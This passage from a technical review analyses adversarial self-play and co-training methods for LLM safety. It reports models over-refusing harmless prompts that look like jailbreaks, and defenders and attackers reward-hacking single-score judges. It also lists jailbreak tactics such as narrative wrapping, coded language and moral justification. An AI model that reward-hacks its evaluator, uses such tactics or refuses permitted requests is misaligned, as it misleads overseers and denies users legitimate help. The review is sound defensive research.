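| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
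| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | 99.1 → 24.0 | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

For the four standard models, the relative improvement averaged across nine safety measures ranged from 33.4% to 45.2%. The method also taught the abliterated Llama to refuse harmful prompts almost from scratch, but the model then refused about a fifth of the harmless prompts that were phrased to look harmful.

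WildJailbreak is a favorable test for Self-RedTeam because its plain requests serve as training seeds and its disguised ones are used for testing. HarmBench is more independent because its 1,500 attacks had already been written for 22 older models. For the Qwen models, the relative falls on HarmBench were about as large as on WildJailbreak. However, ready-made attacks are easier to withstand than attacks aimed at the model under test.

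The headline claim, which Jaques repeated in her talk, is that harmful outputs fell by up to 95%. This matches one result, for Llama-3.1-8B on plain harmful requests, where the rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On disguised requests in the same benchmark, that model's rate fell by 60%, from 23.7% to 9.4%. Jaques also cited a 5% increase in refusals, which matches the fall in this model's compliance from 98.4% to 93.6%. For most readers, the average improvement of about 45% will be a better guide to how this model changed.

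### Does the attacker help?

Liu and colleagues tested what self-play adds by comparing it with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts, in which only the defender trains. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B, again in percentages.

| Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
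| Defender only | 51.4 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Self-play without written reasoning | 30.8 | 3.1 | 94.8 | 37.7 |
| Defender only, with added fine-tuning | 50.5 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with added fine-tuning | 37.2 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

Compared with defender-only training, self-play nearly halved the rate of harmful answers but lowered compliance by about three points. Conversational quality fell sharply in both runs. Liu and colleagues restored it by mixing in ordinary fine-tuning on 30,000 examples. The starting model had written the answers in these examples and then added reasoning to fit them. This raised the AlpacaEval score above its original level but lost some of the safety gain, as the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 27.2% to 37.2%.

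The reasoning format is a likelier cause of the drop in quality than training for the game's reward alone, which is Liu and colleagues' explanation. Self-play without written reasoning used the same game reward, had no added fine-tuning, and scored 37.7. The other Qwen models show the same pattern. On Qwen2.5-14B, leaving out the reasoning also made the model safer on WildJailbreak and HarmBench than the full method did, although its answer rate on harmless prompts was about two points lower. The reasoning did clearly help Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 85.2% of the harmless prompts with it and only 52.8% without it.

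Self-play also compares better with defender-only training on the 14-billion-parameter model than on two smaller models. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with fine-tuning added to both methods, self-play kept its lead on WildJailbreak but had none on HarmBench. On HarmBench, Qwen gave harmful answers 16.1% of the time with self-play and 15.9% with defender-only training. The rates for Llama were 14.4% and 13.7%.

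The defender-only run also seems to have used the plain seeds unchanged, so its defender practised on few if any disguised requests. Some of self-play's advantage may therefore come from practice on disguised requests, whether or not the attacker adapts. A fairer comparison would use a defender trained on rewrites from a frozen attacker, or on WildJailbreak's own disguised prompts, to show how much the co-training itself contributes. Before the added fine-tuning, self-play took only 44 to 48% longer, because the attacker's rewrites add 50% more training samples.

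### The variety of the attacks

The strongest evidence for training against an adapting opponent comes from the attacks. Liu and colleagues trained one attacker against a defender that never changed, much as DeepMind had done in 2022, and compared its attacks with those from self-play. They took about 250 attacks from the end of each run and had GPT-4o label each one with its main tactic from a published list of 35.

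The attacker with the fixed opponent had settled on a single tactic. It wrapped the request in a detailed narrative in 214 of 248 attacks, or 86.3%. It also became much less faithful to its seeds. In self-play no tactic made up more than 30%:

- Softening the request with more nuanced wording: 29.8%
- Wrapping it in a narrative: 27.6%
- Implying the harm without stating it: 24.4%
- Giving the request a moral justification: 10.7%
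- Using pseudonyms or coded language: 6.7%

An entropy measure turns such a list into one number. If $p_i$ is the share of tactic *i*, the entropy and the effective number of tactics are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = 2^H$$

Five equally common tactics would give an effective number of five. Self-play had an entropy of 2.20, which gives an effective number of 4.6, while the attacker with the fixed opponent had an entropy of 0.90 and an effective number of 1.9.

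A trick that works on a fixed defender keeps working, as DeepMind's questions about invisibility did. In self-play, the defender learns to resist the trick, so the attacker earns less reward for it and has reason to try other tactics.

This is good evidence that self-play prevents diversity collapse, but the evidence that it discovers many new attacks is weaker. Five of the 35 tactics account for 99.2% of the self-play sample, although Jaques suggested that the changing incentives force the attacker to "eventually cover the entire space of attacks". When Liu and colleagues measured diversity by similarity of meaning, self-play attacks were only 4.1% more diverse than those of the untrained starting model. The 17.8% increase reported in their abstract is relative to the attacker whose diversity had collapsed.

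The claim that the attacks are novel also rests on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The starting model's perplexity was 8.62 on its own attacks and 24.74 on those from self-play with added fine-tuning. This is only weak evidence of novelty, because unusual wording can raise perplexity even when the strategy is not new.

It is also unclear whether varied attacks are what make the defender robust. Among the self-play runs, the one without written reasoning produced the least varied attacks, yet its defender had the best HarmBench result in the table for Qwen2.5-14B. Training against an attacker that keeps changing may matter more than training against a wide range of attacks, though the published runs don't separate the two effects.

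### Is the defender gaming WildGuard?

A defender trained on WildGuard's scores might learn what WildGuard accepts without becoming safer. Liu and colleagues give three reasons to think this did not happen.

1. They retrained Qwen2.5-7B with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, as the evaluator, and tested the result with WildGuard. If the original gains came from exploiting WildGuard, they should have shrunk. Instead, 8 of 11 measures were better than after training with WildGuard itself.
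2. They tested the models against three attack methods that adapt to their target, using HarmBench's classifier and GPT-4o as judges. Attack success fell in every case.
3. Four of the benchmarks (XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench) come with their own labels of which prompts are harmful. Liu and colleagues report improvement on all of them.

Changing the classifier is the most persuasive of these because it tests the suspicion directly. However, it covers only one model, and the two measures that got worse both tracked benign compliance, so training with Qwen3Guard may just have made the defender slightly more cautious. The two classifiers could also share blind spots, which swapping one for the other would not reveal.

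The argument from labelled benchmarks is weaker than it looks, because the labels only identify which prompts are harmful, and the evaluation still uses a classifier to decide whether an answer is a refusal. The claim of improvement on all four is also slightly too strong, since Llama-3.1-8B's rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

The checks make it unlikely that the defender learned tricks specific to WildGuard. They cannot rule out mistakes that all the judges share, because none of the three relies on people reading the answers. In MART, human raters found a smaller improvement than the reward model's scores had suggested.

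## AdvGame: two models with different goals and a judge that compares answers

AdvGame drops Self-RedTeam's shared weights and zero-sum reward, and replaces its classifier with a judge that compares answers. Researchers at Meta released it in December 2025, and Paulus and colleagues presented the final version at ICML 2026. In their tests, it produced much safer defenders than Self-RedTeam. Most of the gain seems to come from how the judge works and from a technique that stabilizes training, while the attacker's ability to learn contributed less.

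### Two sets of weights

Self-play works well when progress in one role helps the other. For example, a model that sets itself mathematical problems gets better at mathematics both by writing them and by solving them. Paulus and colleagues argue that safety training is different because the attacker and defender have conflicting rewards. An attacker that shares the defender's weights may write milder or less varied attacks. It may also refuse to write any, as Self-RedTeam's Llama attacker often did.

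The AdvGame paper also makes the stronger claim that a model able to write harmful attacks under the right prompt will necessarily be unsafe as a defender. That goes too far, because disguising a request for dangerous instructions takes much less dangerous knowledge than providing the instructions, and Self-RedTeam's Qwen models became safer as defenders even though they almost never refused to attack.

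Separate weights have the practical advantage of letting the two players start from different models. For the Llama experiments, Paulus and colleagues started the attacker from the abliterated Llama and the defender from the ordinary one. Under self-play, starting from the abliterated model would have removed the defender's refusals too.

AdvGame requires training a second model, but developers can reuse the attacker to test other models. With ten attempts per request, the attacker trained alongside the Qwen defender got harmful answers from the original Qwen on 55.6% of HarmBench requests, and from the defender it trained with on 11.3%.

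### How a zero-sum reward can favour gibberish

AdvGame's judge prefers the better deflection when the seed is harmful and the more compliant answer when the seed is harmless. The simplest reward for the attacker would reverse these preferences, but it would also reward the attacker for merely confusing the defender. If a confusing rewrite makes the defender produce gibberish, the attacker wins on both kinds of seed, because gibberish is neither a good deflection nor a compliant answer. Confusing a model is easier than deceiving it, so the attacker would probably learn to confuse the defender, which would then get little practice against real jailbreaks.

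Paulus and colleagues argue this without publishing a run in which it happens. The argument also applies better to their own judge than to Self-RedTeam's classifier, WildGuard, which would presumably label gibberish a harmless answer. If the prompt is harmless, that label gives the attacker its lowest reward. If the prompt is harmful, it gives the attacker much less than a harmful answer would.

Their remedy is to swap the two standards for the attacker instead of reversing them.

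| Seed | The defender's winning answer | The attacker's winning rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | The one that deflects better | The one whose answer complies more |
| Harmless | The one that complies more | The one whose answer deflects better |

The attacker now succeeds only by making a harmful request look harmless or a harmless one look harmful. Neither player gets a reward for gibberish, so the game is no longer zero-sum. It is still close to zero-sum when the answers are readable, because the judge's instructions define deflection as the opposite of compliance.

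Those instructions also change which safe answers the defender learns to give. On their scale from 0 to 10, a direct answer to a harmful request scores 0 to 2, a flat refusal 3 to 5, and an answer that engages with the subject and offers safe related information 8 to 10. Self-RedTeam, by contrast, gives its highest reward to a flat refusal. As a side effect, AdvGame's attacker should earn more on harmless seeds for drawing out a vague, evasive answer than an outright refusal.

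### One training step

For each seed, the step runs as follows:

1. The attacker, which knows whether the seed is harmful, writes two rewrites.
2. The faithfulness judge checks each rewrite separately and gives a yes or a no.
3. The defender writes two answers to each faithful rewrite.
4. The judge compares the two answers to each rewrite. The winner and loser form a training pair for the defender.
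5. The judge takes the winning answer to each rewrite and compares those two. The result decides which rewrite wins, and the two rewrites form a training pair for the attacker.

If only one rewrite is faithful, it wins regardless of how the defender answered. If neither is faithful, the step skips the seed. This rule is stricter than Self-RedTeam's faithfulness bonus, which an attacker can give up for a larger reward elsewhere.

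The attacker's instructions define faithfulness differently for harmful and harmless seeds. For a harmful seed, an answer to the rewrite must also answer the seed. For a harmless seed, an answer to the seed must also answer the rewrite, which should stop the attacker from adding a harmful demand.

Suppose the seed is harmful and the attacker has written two rewrites of it. The defender gives one harmful answer and one good deflection to the first, and two harmful answers to the second. From the first pair, the defender learns to prefer the deflection. The attacker's comparison is then between that deflection and the less bad of the two harmful answers, and it favors the second rewrite because that answer complies more. An attack therefore does best when even the defender's better answer is harmful. Paulus and colleagues call this training "optimistic", and it produced a slightly better defender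 than comparing ordinary answers.

Both players then learn through DPO. For the attacker, the DPO loss compares the winning rewrite, $x_w$, with the losing one, $x_l$:

$$L_A = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(x_w) - \Delta(x_l)]\big)$$

As before, Δ is an output's log-probability minus its log-probability under the reference model. The defender's loss has the same form, with answers in place of rewrites. The attacker's probabilities depend on the seed and its class, but the defender's depend only on the rewrite, so the defender must infer from the wording alone whether the seed was harmful.

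That restriction weakens the theory. Paulus and colleagues show that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium if each player can freely set the probability of every possible output. Unlike Self-RedTeam's theorem, the result does not guarantee that the defender is safe at that equilibrium. The proof also describes an easier game than the one in training, because it lets the equilibrium defender's answer depend on the seed and its class. The real defender sees a rewrite that could have come from either class of seed, so its best answer depends on how often the attacker turns harmful seeds into prompts like this one.

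### Averaged weights

Each player has a second copy whose weights are a moving average of the player's past weights. This copy changes more slowly, and it writes all the rewrites and answers used for training. DPO can learn from text that another model wrote, whereas GRPO works best on the current model's own output.

Paulus and colleagues set the averaging constant to 0.95 and call it a decay rate. A decay rate of 0.95 normally means the average keeps 95% of its old value at each step and takes 5% from the newest weights, so weights from 14 steps ago count about half as much as the latest ones. Their printed formula swaps the two shares, which is probably a mistake because the average would then have almost no lag behind the newest weights.

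MART's models, like AdvGame's, trained against older versions of their opponents, and in MART this lag looked like a weakness. AdvGame's lag is much shorter, and Paulus and colleagues suggest that without it a model may overfit to its most recent changes.

### Results on two models

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on plain requests from WildJailbreak. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen judged the game for Qwen2.5-7B, and a 70-billion-parameter abliterated Llama judged the game for Llama-3.1-8B. In the final tests, GPT-4o decided whether answers were harmful. All figures in the table below are percentages. The HarmBench, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest columns give ASR on ready-made attacks. ArenaHard tests conversational quality by having a judge model compare answers.

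| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 38.6 | 100.0 | 82.4 | 55.5 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 82.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 94.4 | 81.2 | 61.3 |
| Llama, original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 29.7 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 33.6 |
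| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 9.8 | 72.8 | 75.6 | 13.6 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 69.9 | 88.0 | 41.0 |

The Qwen result is more impressive. The attack success rate fell by at least 85% on all three benchmarks, while the defender still answered 94.4% of the harmless prompts. General knowledge, measured by the MMLU benchmark, stayed at 71.8%. The score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 68.1% to 64.5%, about as much as under Self-RedTeam.

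The comparison with Self-RedTeam is uneven. AdvGame's runs were allowed up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, while Self-RedTeam's took two to four hours on four, so AdvGame may have used 50 times as much computing or more. Its judges were also roughly five and ten times the size of WildGuard. For Llama, Paulus and colleagues trained their own Self-RedTeam model from the public code, and it was more prone to refuse than the original. It answered 72.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with the 93.6% Liu and colleagues reported for the original.

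AdvGame's Llama defender has a similar fault. Its compliance on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which have the structure of a jailbreak without the harmful request, fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, so it failed to answer about three in ten. Its compliance rose on XSTest, where the questions contain alarming words instead. The defender had apparently learned to treat the structure of a jailbreak as a sign of harm.

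Paulus and colleagues attribute the drop to the Llama attacker. They think it was weaker than the Qwen attacker and seldom found harmless rewrites that could provoke a deflection, so the defender got too little practice at answering them. They cite the similar drop in their Self-RedTeam Llama as support, but this is weak evidence because Liu and colleagues found a much smaller drop. Adding varied harmless prompts with a jailbreak's structure to the training data is a known remedy, but they left it out to study the two players alone. The loss function also had an effect. AdvGame-IPO-MD, a version with a squared-error loss, answered 78.8% of the same prompts at almost the same WildJailbreak ASR, 6.3%.

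The Llama defender answered 69.9% of these harmless prompts, more than three other defences built on the closely related Llama 3. LifelongSA, the most extreme of the three, cut WildJailbreak ASR to 0.1% but answered only 11.2% of the prompts. LLM-LAT came closest to AdvGame, with an ASR of 5.75% and compliance of 68.0%, but its ArenaHard score was half of AdvGame's. AdvGame was clearly less safe than all three on one benchmark, the DAN collection of jailbreaks.

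### Attacker, judge and averaging compared

To find out which parts of the system matter, Paulus and colleagues removed them one at a time in the Qwen experiment.

| Version | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen, no safety game | 31.6 | 69.6 | 55.5 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 61.3 |
| Attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1 | 16.6 | 61.8 |
| Judge scores answers singly | 14.1 | 30.8 | 56.3 |
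| No averaged weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 60.6 |

In the third row, the attacker learned only to produce its output in the right format. It still rewrote every seed, so the defender practised on disguised requests. This is close to the comparison missing from the Self-RedTeam experiments. Practice against an attacker that never got better at attacking gave 87% of the full reduction on WildJailbreak and nearly all of it on HarmBench.

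Training the attacker helped, since the WildJailbreak ASR was about twice as high without it. The HarmBench ASR rose only from 4.7% to 5.1% without it, a change small enough to be chance. Both benchmarks use ready-made attacks, though, and training the attacker might matter more against opponents who adapt to the defender.

Changing the judge did more damage. The same model scored answers one at a time instead of comparing two, and the higher-scoring answer won. ASR roughly tripled on HarmBench and more than tripled on WildJailbreak. The judge has so much influence partly because it chooses the winners for both the attacker and the defender. A stronger attacker gives the defender harder prompts, but the defender still learns whichever answers the judge prefers, including bad ones.

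The models seem to have exploited the single scores during training. Both players received higher rewards than in the full system, even though the finished defender was less safe and less useful. Different judges produced the two sets of rewards, so their levels aren't strictly comparable. But Paulus and colleagues saw the same pattern of higher rewards when they replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one, and they suspect reward hacking there too. Rising rewards are therefore poor evidence that a defender is becoming safer.

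Removing the averaged weights did the most harm, leaving only a third of the full reduction on WildJailbreak. The size of this effect is a little hard to interpret because the full system also uses the averaged copies as its finished models, so some of the benefit may come from averaging the final weights rather than from the steadier training text. With GRPO in place of DPO, generating text from the averaged copies made safety worse, raising HarmBench ASR from 14.9% to 33.6%.

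No row tests the separate weights or the swapped rewards. The nearest evidence is the GRPO version of AdvGame, which keeps both features but trains on single scores. Paulus and colleagues call it the closest of their variants to Self-RedTeam. On Qwen, its ASR was 14.9% on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak, compared with 16.8% and 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. The larger judge and the longer runs could explain those differences, so the case against self-play and zero-sum rewards still rests mainly on argument.

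### Whether comparing answers is generally better

AdvGame's judge reads both answers, writes out its reasoning and gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, rather than just naming a winner. The ablation therefore shows the value of comparing the two answers side by side, but provides little evidence about whether numerical scores are a bad idea.

Side-by-side judging can also make a judge easier to sway with superficial changes. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers and rewrote the one a judge had ranked lower, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without improving its substance. Judges that compared the answers then changed their preference in about 35% of cases, against 9% for judges that scored each answer separately. For Llama-3.3-70B, the model behind the abliterated judge in AdvGame's Llama runs, the average rates were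 37.8% when comparing answers and 8.8% when scoring them separately.

Both findings can be right. AdvGame's judge compares two answers from the same defender, and these probably differ less in style than the rewritten answers did. A slight preference for a style could still build up over a thousand steps, and the Qwen results show a faint sign of this. ArenaHard rose from 55.5% to 61.3%, but AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, fell from 29.9% to 27.6%, so longer answers may explain part of the ArenaHard rise.

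Ties may also explain why single scores did so badly in AdvGame. Tripathi and colleagues found that when two answers were equally good, single scores tied 85 to 93% of the time and side-by-side judgements only 2 to 7%. They count this in favour of single scores, since a tie is the correct result for such answers. But DPO can't learn from a tie, because neither answer is preferred, and two answers from one defender must often be close in quality. The run with single scores may therefore have had fewer useful pairs to learn from, whether or not the models also exploited the judge.

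Paulus and colleagues cite *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) in support of comparisons. But in that paper's main experiments, DPO and GRPO performed about equally well on mathematics and on following instructions when both trained on fresh outputs, so learning from preferences has no general advantage over learning from scores. The evidence within AdvGame is also mixed. In the GRPO version, showing the judge both answers improved safety but made the defender less useful, and Paulus and colleagues went back to single scores for their main results. They write of the advantage of comparisons, "we're not claiming that this universally holds", and add that a better reward model might remove part of the problem.

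### WaltzRL: training without an opponent

Another group at Meta, working with Johns Hopkins University, also trained two models together but had them cooperate. In WaltzRL, the system of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, a conversation agent answers the user and a feedback agent checks the answer. If the feedback agent finds it unsafe or needlessly cautious, it writes advice, and the conversation agent revises its answer. The conversation agent earns 1 for an answer that is both safe and not an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's main reward is the change that its advice produces:

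$$R_{\text{advice}} = R(\text{revised answer}) - R(\text{first answer})$$

The feedback agent gets a reward of 1 for advice that repairs a bad answer and −1 for advice that spoils a good one. It gets this reward only if it has also classified the first answer correctly. Without that condition, its classifications became less accurate during training.

There is no trained attacker. The harmful prompts are ready-made attacks from WildJailbreak, and the harmless ones come from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that models tend to refuse. On Llama-3.1-8B, ASR fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on WildJailbreak and from 40.4% to 6.2% on FORTRESS, a benchmark that supplied no training prompts. The share of OR-Bench prompts refused fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. Training the conversation agent alone, with the same reward, lowered WildJailbreak ASR to 13.2% and OR-Bench refusals to 11.9%, so adding the feedback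 agent improved safety much more than it reduced refusals.

Training the two agents together mattered most for over-refusal. When Zhang and colleagues froze the conversation agent and trained only the feedback agent, the refusal rate on OR-Bench was 22.4%. The content of the advice also mattered. The refusal rate was 28.2% when the advice was a fixed sentence, based on the correct classification, that told the model to avoid unsafe content or to stop refusing. They suggest that a model needs a reason before it will answer a request that looks risky.

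These ASRs can't be ranked against AdvGame's. The original Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 39.0% of WildJailbreak attacks in the WaltzRL tests, 58.6% in AdvGame's and 67.5% in Self-RedTeam's, and differences in the evaluators probably explain much of that spread. WaltzRL also needs both models after training, whereas AdvGame's developers can deploy the defender alone. This adds little work on ordinary requests, because the feedback agent stepped in on only 6.7% of AlpacaEval prompts. It stepped in on fewer than half of the prompts even in the two sets consisting only of attacks or of requests that models tend to refuse.

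## TriPlay-RL: training the evaluator as well

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame each use a fixed evaluator, so any systematic mistake it makes stays in the training signal for the whole run. TriPlay-RL trains the evaluator too. Tan and colleagues released the system in January 2026 and presented it in July at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing. Its attacker and defender both improved considerably, but no experiment shows how much of this came from training the evaluator. In the run with the best results, the evaluator scored 97% on the researchers' own test before training began.

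### Why a fixed evaluator might fall behind

The paper begins its argument for training the evaluator with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The rules of chess determine who wins, and a program can check a mathematical answer against the correct one. Harmfulness can't be checked this way because it depends on context and judgement. Tan and colleagues conclude that a fixed evaluator will struggle to give reliable guidance over a long training run.

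If an evaluator's standard of harm is wrong, more training won't help unless the new labels come from a better judge. But an evaluator with a sound standard can also lose accuracy as the attacks change, because the prompts and answers late in a run may be unlike any it was trained on. Training it on fresh examples from the run could plausibly help.

Other recent systems keep the evaluator fixed. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) train an attacker and a defender with a ready-made classifier, Qwen3Guard, as the evaluator, then re-score the results with two other judges. *Peer Pressure* (2026) is mainly about code security, but it includes a jailbreak version in which a frozen classifier, never the defender being trained, labels the answers. The main attraction of a frozen evaluator is that it can't drift along with the models it scores.

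### One iteration

The three roles are separate models, so the method is co-training, although the paper's title calls it self-play. All three start as copies of the same Qwen3 model, with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters depending on the run.

In each iteration, the attacker trains alone for 200 steps while the defender stays frozen, then the defender trains for 50 steps and the evaluator for 50. AdvGRPO, by comparison, switches sides every ten steps. TriPlay-RL's defender trains on prompts from the newest attacker, unlike MART's defender, which was a full round behind.

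Tan and colleagues started with only 200 requests from HarmBench, all of them harmful. They combined each with nine techniques for disguising a request, which gave the attacker 1,800 prompts to work from.

### The attacker's reward

The attacker's reward has three parts:

$$R_A = \sum_i w_i R_i + R_{\text{sem}} - P_{\text{div}}$$

The first part is the multi-target term. The attacker sends each rewrite to the defender and two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4.6. $R_i$ is the reward for the outcome against model *i*. The weight $w_i$ is 0.6 for the defender and 0.2 for each of the others, so a rewrite that fools only the defender misses 40% of the possible reward. The two extra models aren't trained, so the attacker has some fixed targets while the defender changes.

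The attacker gets the bonus $R_{\text{sem}}$ only if a judge model finds that the rewrite has kept the seed's meaning and purpose. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) instead sets the whole reward to zero when the attacker's output strays too far from the seed. TriPlay-RL only withholds the bonus, so an unfaithful rewrite can still earn the multi-target reward. Whether the attacker gains by drifting from the seed depends on the sizes of $R_i$ and $R_{\text{sem}}$, which Tan and colleagues don't give.

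$P_{\text{div}}$ is the diversity penalty. It compares each newly successful rewrite with a pool of earlier successes in two ways. Self-BLEU measures how many sequences of three, four or five words they share, and cosine similarity compares numerical representations of their meaning. Each similarity *x* then goes through the same function:

$$y(x) = e^{kx} - 1, \qquad k = \ln\frac{11}{6}$$

If *x* is 0, then *y* is 0. If *x* is 1, a complete match, then $e^k$ is 11/6 and *y* is 5/6. Self-BLEU has a weight of 2 and cosine similarity a weight of 4, so an exact copy receives a penalty of 6 × 5/6, or 5. Tan and colleagues write that they set *k* to match the scale of the other rewards, so they probably chose the unusual value of 11/6 to make the maximum penalty a round number.

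| Similarity on both measures | *y* | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.164 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.354 | 2.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.576 | 3.45 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 5.00 |

The curve bends upwards only a little. A rewrite that is half similar to the pool pays 42% of what an exact copy pays.

The formulas in the January 2026 version don't produce this penalty, because both similarity measures have a minus sign in front. Taken literally, an exact copy would have *x* = −1 and *y* = 6/11 − 1, or −5/11. The reward subtracts the penalty, so the attacker would gain 2.73 for copying itself. The minus signs are almost certainly a mistake, since the formula for the diversity score later in the paper uses the same two symbols as positive similarities. They would suit a bonus for novelty, and Tan and colleagues took the idea from curiosity-driven red-teaming, an earlier method that rewards attackers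 for finding new cases. The printed cosine formula also adds up similarities over the whole pool, although the text describes an average. With a sum, a hundred earlier prompts at a similarity of 0.5 would give *x* = 50 and an enormous penalty.

Yu and colleagues, who call TriPlay-RL the closest system to theirs, object that even a working penalty acts only on the surface of the text, so an attacker can avoid it by rewording the same strategy. "Surface" is slightly too strong, because the penalty is based on meaning, but the main objection seems right. If an attacker uses the same trick on two unrelated seeds, the rewrites will differ in meaning because the seeds do, and the penalty will count them as varied. Yu and colleagues didn't run TriPlay-RL, so how much its attackers exploit this is unknown.

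### The defender's reward

The defender gets −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a bare refusal and +1 for safe, useful guidance. This removes the incentive to refuse everything. An attempt at guidance has an expected reward of 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the chance that the evaluator judges it unsafe, so trying is better than refusing whenever *p* is below one half.

That allows a lot of risk. A defender with a 40% chance of saying something harmful still has an expected reward of 0.2, more than it would get for refusing. If the penalty for an unsafe answer were *c* instead of 1, trying would beat refusing only when *p* was below 1/(1 + *c*), so a penalty of 9 would lower the threshold to 10%. The symmetrical reward may do little damage in practice, because the defender gets an even higher reward if it learns to give guidance with hardly any risk. But on requests where it can't learn this, the reward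 favours risking an unsafe answer over refusing.

The defender also never practises on harmless requests, so it could learn to answer every prompt with cautious advice, even those that need a direct answer. Tan and colleagues tested safety on four benchmarks (AIR-Bench 2024, JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak and S-Eval) and general ability on four others, but none of their reported results covers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They concede that their approach doesn't fully resolve over-refusal, but they don't measure it.

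### A vote in place of human labels

The evaluator sorts answers into the same three classes that set the defender's reward. It is instructed to judge the answer and disregard whether the question was risky. Its training examples are the attacker's prompts from the run, each paired with the answers of the defender and the two extra models.

Other models supply the evaluator's training labels. Several existing safety models vote on whether an answer is safe, and the majority decides. A second set of models, the "utility experts", then separates bare refusals from useful guidance. The resulting label is one of the three classes. Tan and colleagues don't list the voting models, but their appendix includes prompts for two safety classifiers, Octopus-SEval and Meta's Llama Guard 3, which are presumably among them. They also don't give a formula for the evaluator's reward, which is presumably higher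 when the evaluator's class matches the label.

A vote corrects mistakes only when the voters make different ones. Suppose three safety models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, but it stays at 10% if all three models miss the same kinds of harm. Tan and colleagues chose models of different types to reduce shared errors, but they don't report how often the models' votes differed.

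The design never updates the voters, so the standard of harm is still fixed, and training only gives the evaluator practice at applying it to the newest attacks. That practice could be useful, and running a single evaluator at every step takes less compute than running a whole panel. But relying on a fixed panel is hard to reconcile with the original argument. If judgements of harm depend too much on context for a fixed evaluator, they should also depend too much on context for a fixed panel.

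### Attack and defence over the iterations

To test the attacker, Tan and colleagues had Qwen3-8B generate 1,125 plain harmful requests. They gave the same requests to the attacker at different stages of training, sent its rewrites to three outside models, and used GPT-5.2 to judge the answers. They also trained a version of the attacker against the defender alone, without the two extra targets, and compared the two versions at the fourth iteration. The table gives ASR in percent.

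| Tested model | Before training | Iteration 4, defender as only target | Iteration 4, several targets | Iteration 16, several targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 22.8 | 29.1 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 60.1 | 64.1 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 60.0 | 77.6 | 85.4 | 90.0 |

The first and last columns of figures are for the 14-billion-parameter attacker. Tan and colleagues don't give the size of the attacker at iteration 4. If it was the same size, 85 to 92% of the improvement came in the first quarter of the training.

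The extra targets added four to eight points, which is a useful gain, but this is a fairly easy test of transfer. As their names indicate, the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B and the Nemotron model on Llama 3.1, so the tested models are closely related to those the attacker trained against. Tan and colleagues don't report how often the attacker beat its own defender at each stage, which would show whether the two kept pace.

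Over ten iterations, the attack success rate against the 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench. The smaller defenders also became safer on all four safety benchmarks, with some fluctuation, but the 14-billion-parameter model finished with the lowest attack success rate.

General ability hardly changed. Across three model sizes and four benchmarks of coding, science, mathematics and instruction-following, seven of the 12 scores rose and five fell. The two largest changes were on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where the 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.2 points and the 8-billion-parameter model gained 2.6. Tan and colleagues suggest that the +1 for useful guidance protected these abilities, but they didn't train a defender without it for comparison. They also didn't test conversational quality, where Self-RedTeam's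 defender lost most before its makers added ordinary fine-tuning.

### How accurate the evaluator was

The evaluators' accuracy on Tan and colleagues' own test set rose at every size.

| Evaluator | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | 54.9% | 64.3% |
| 14 billion parameters | 97.0% | 98.2% |

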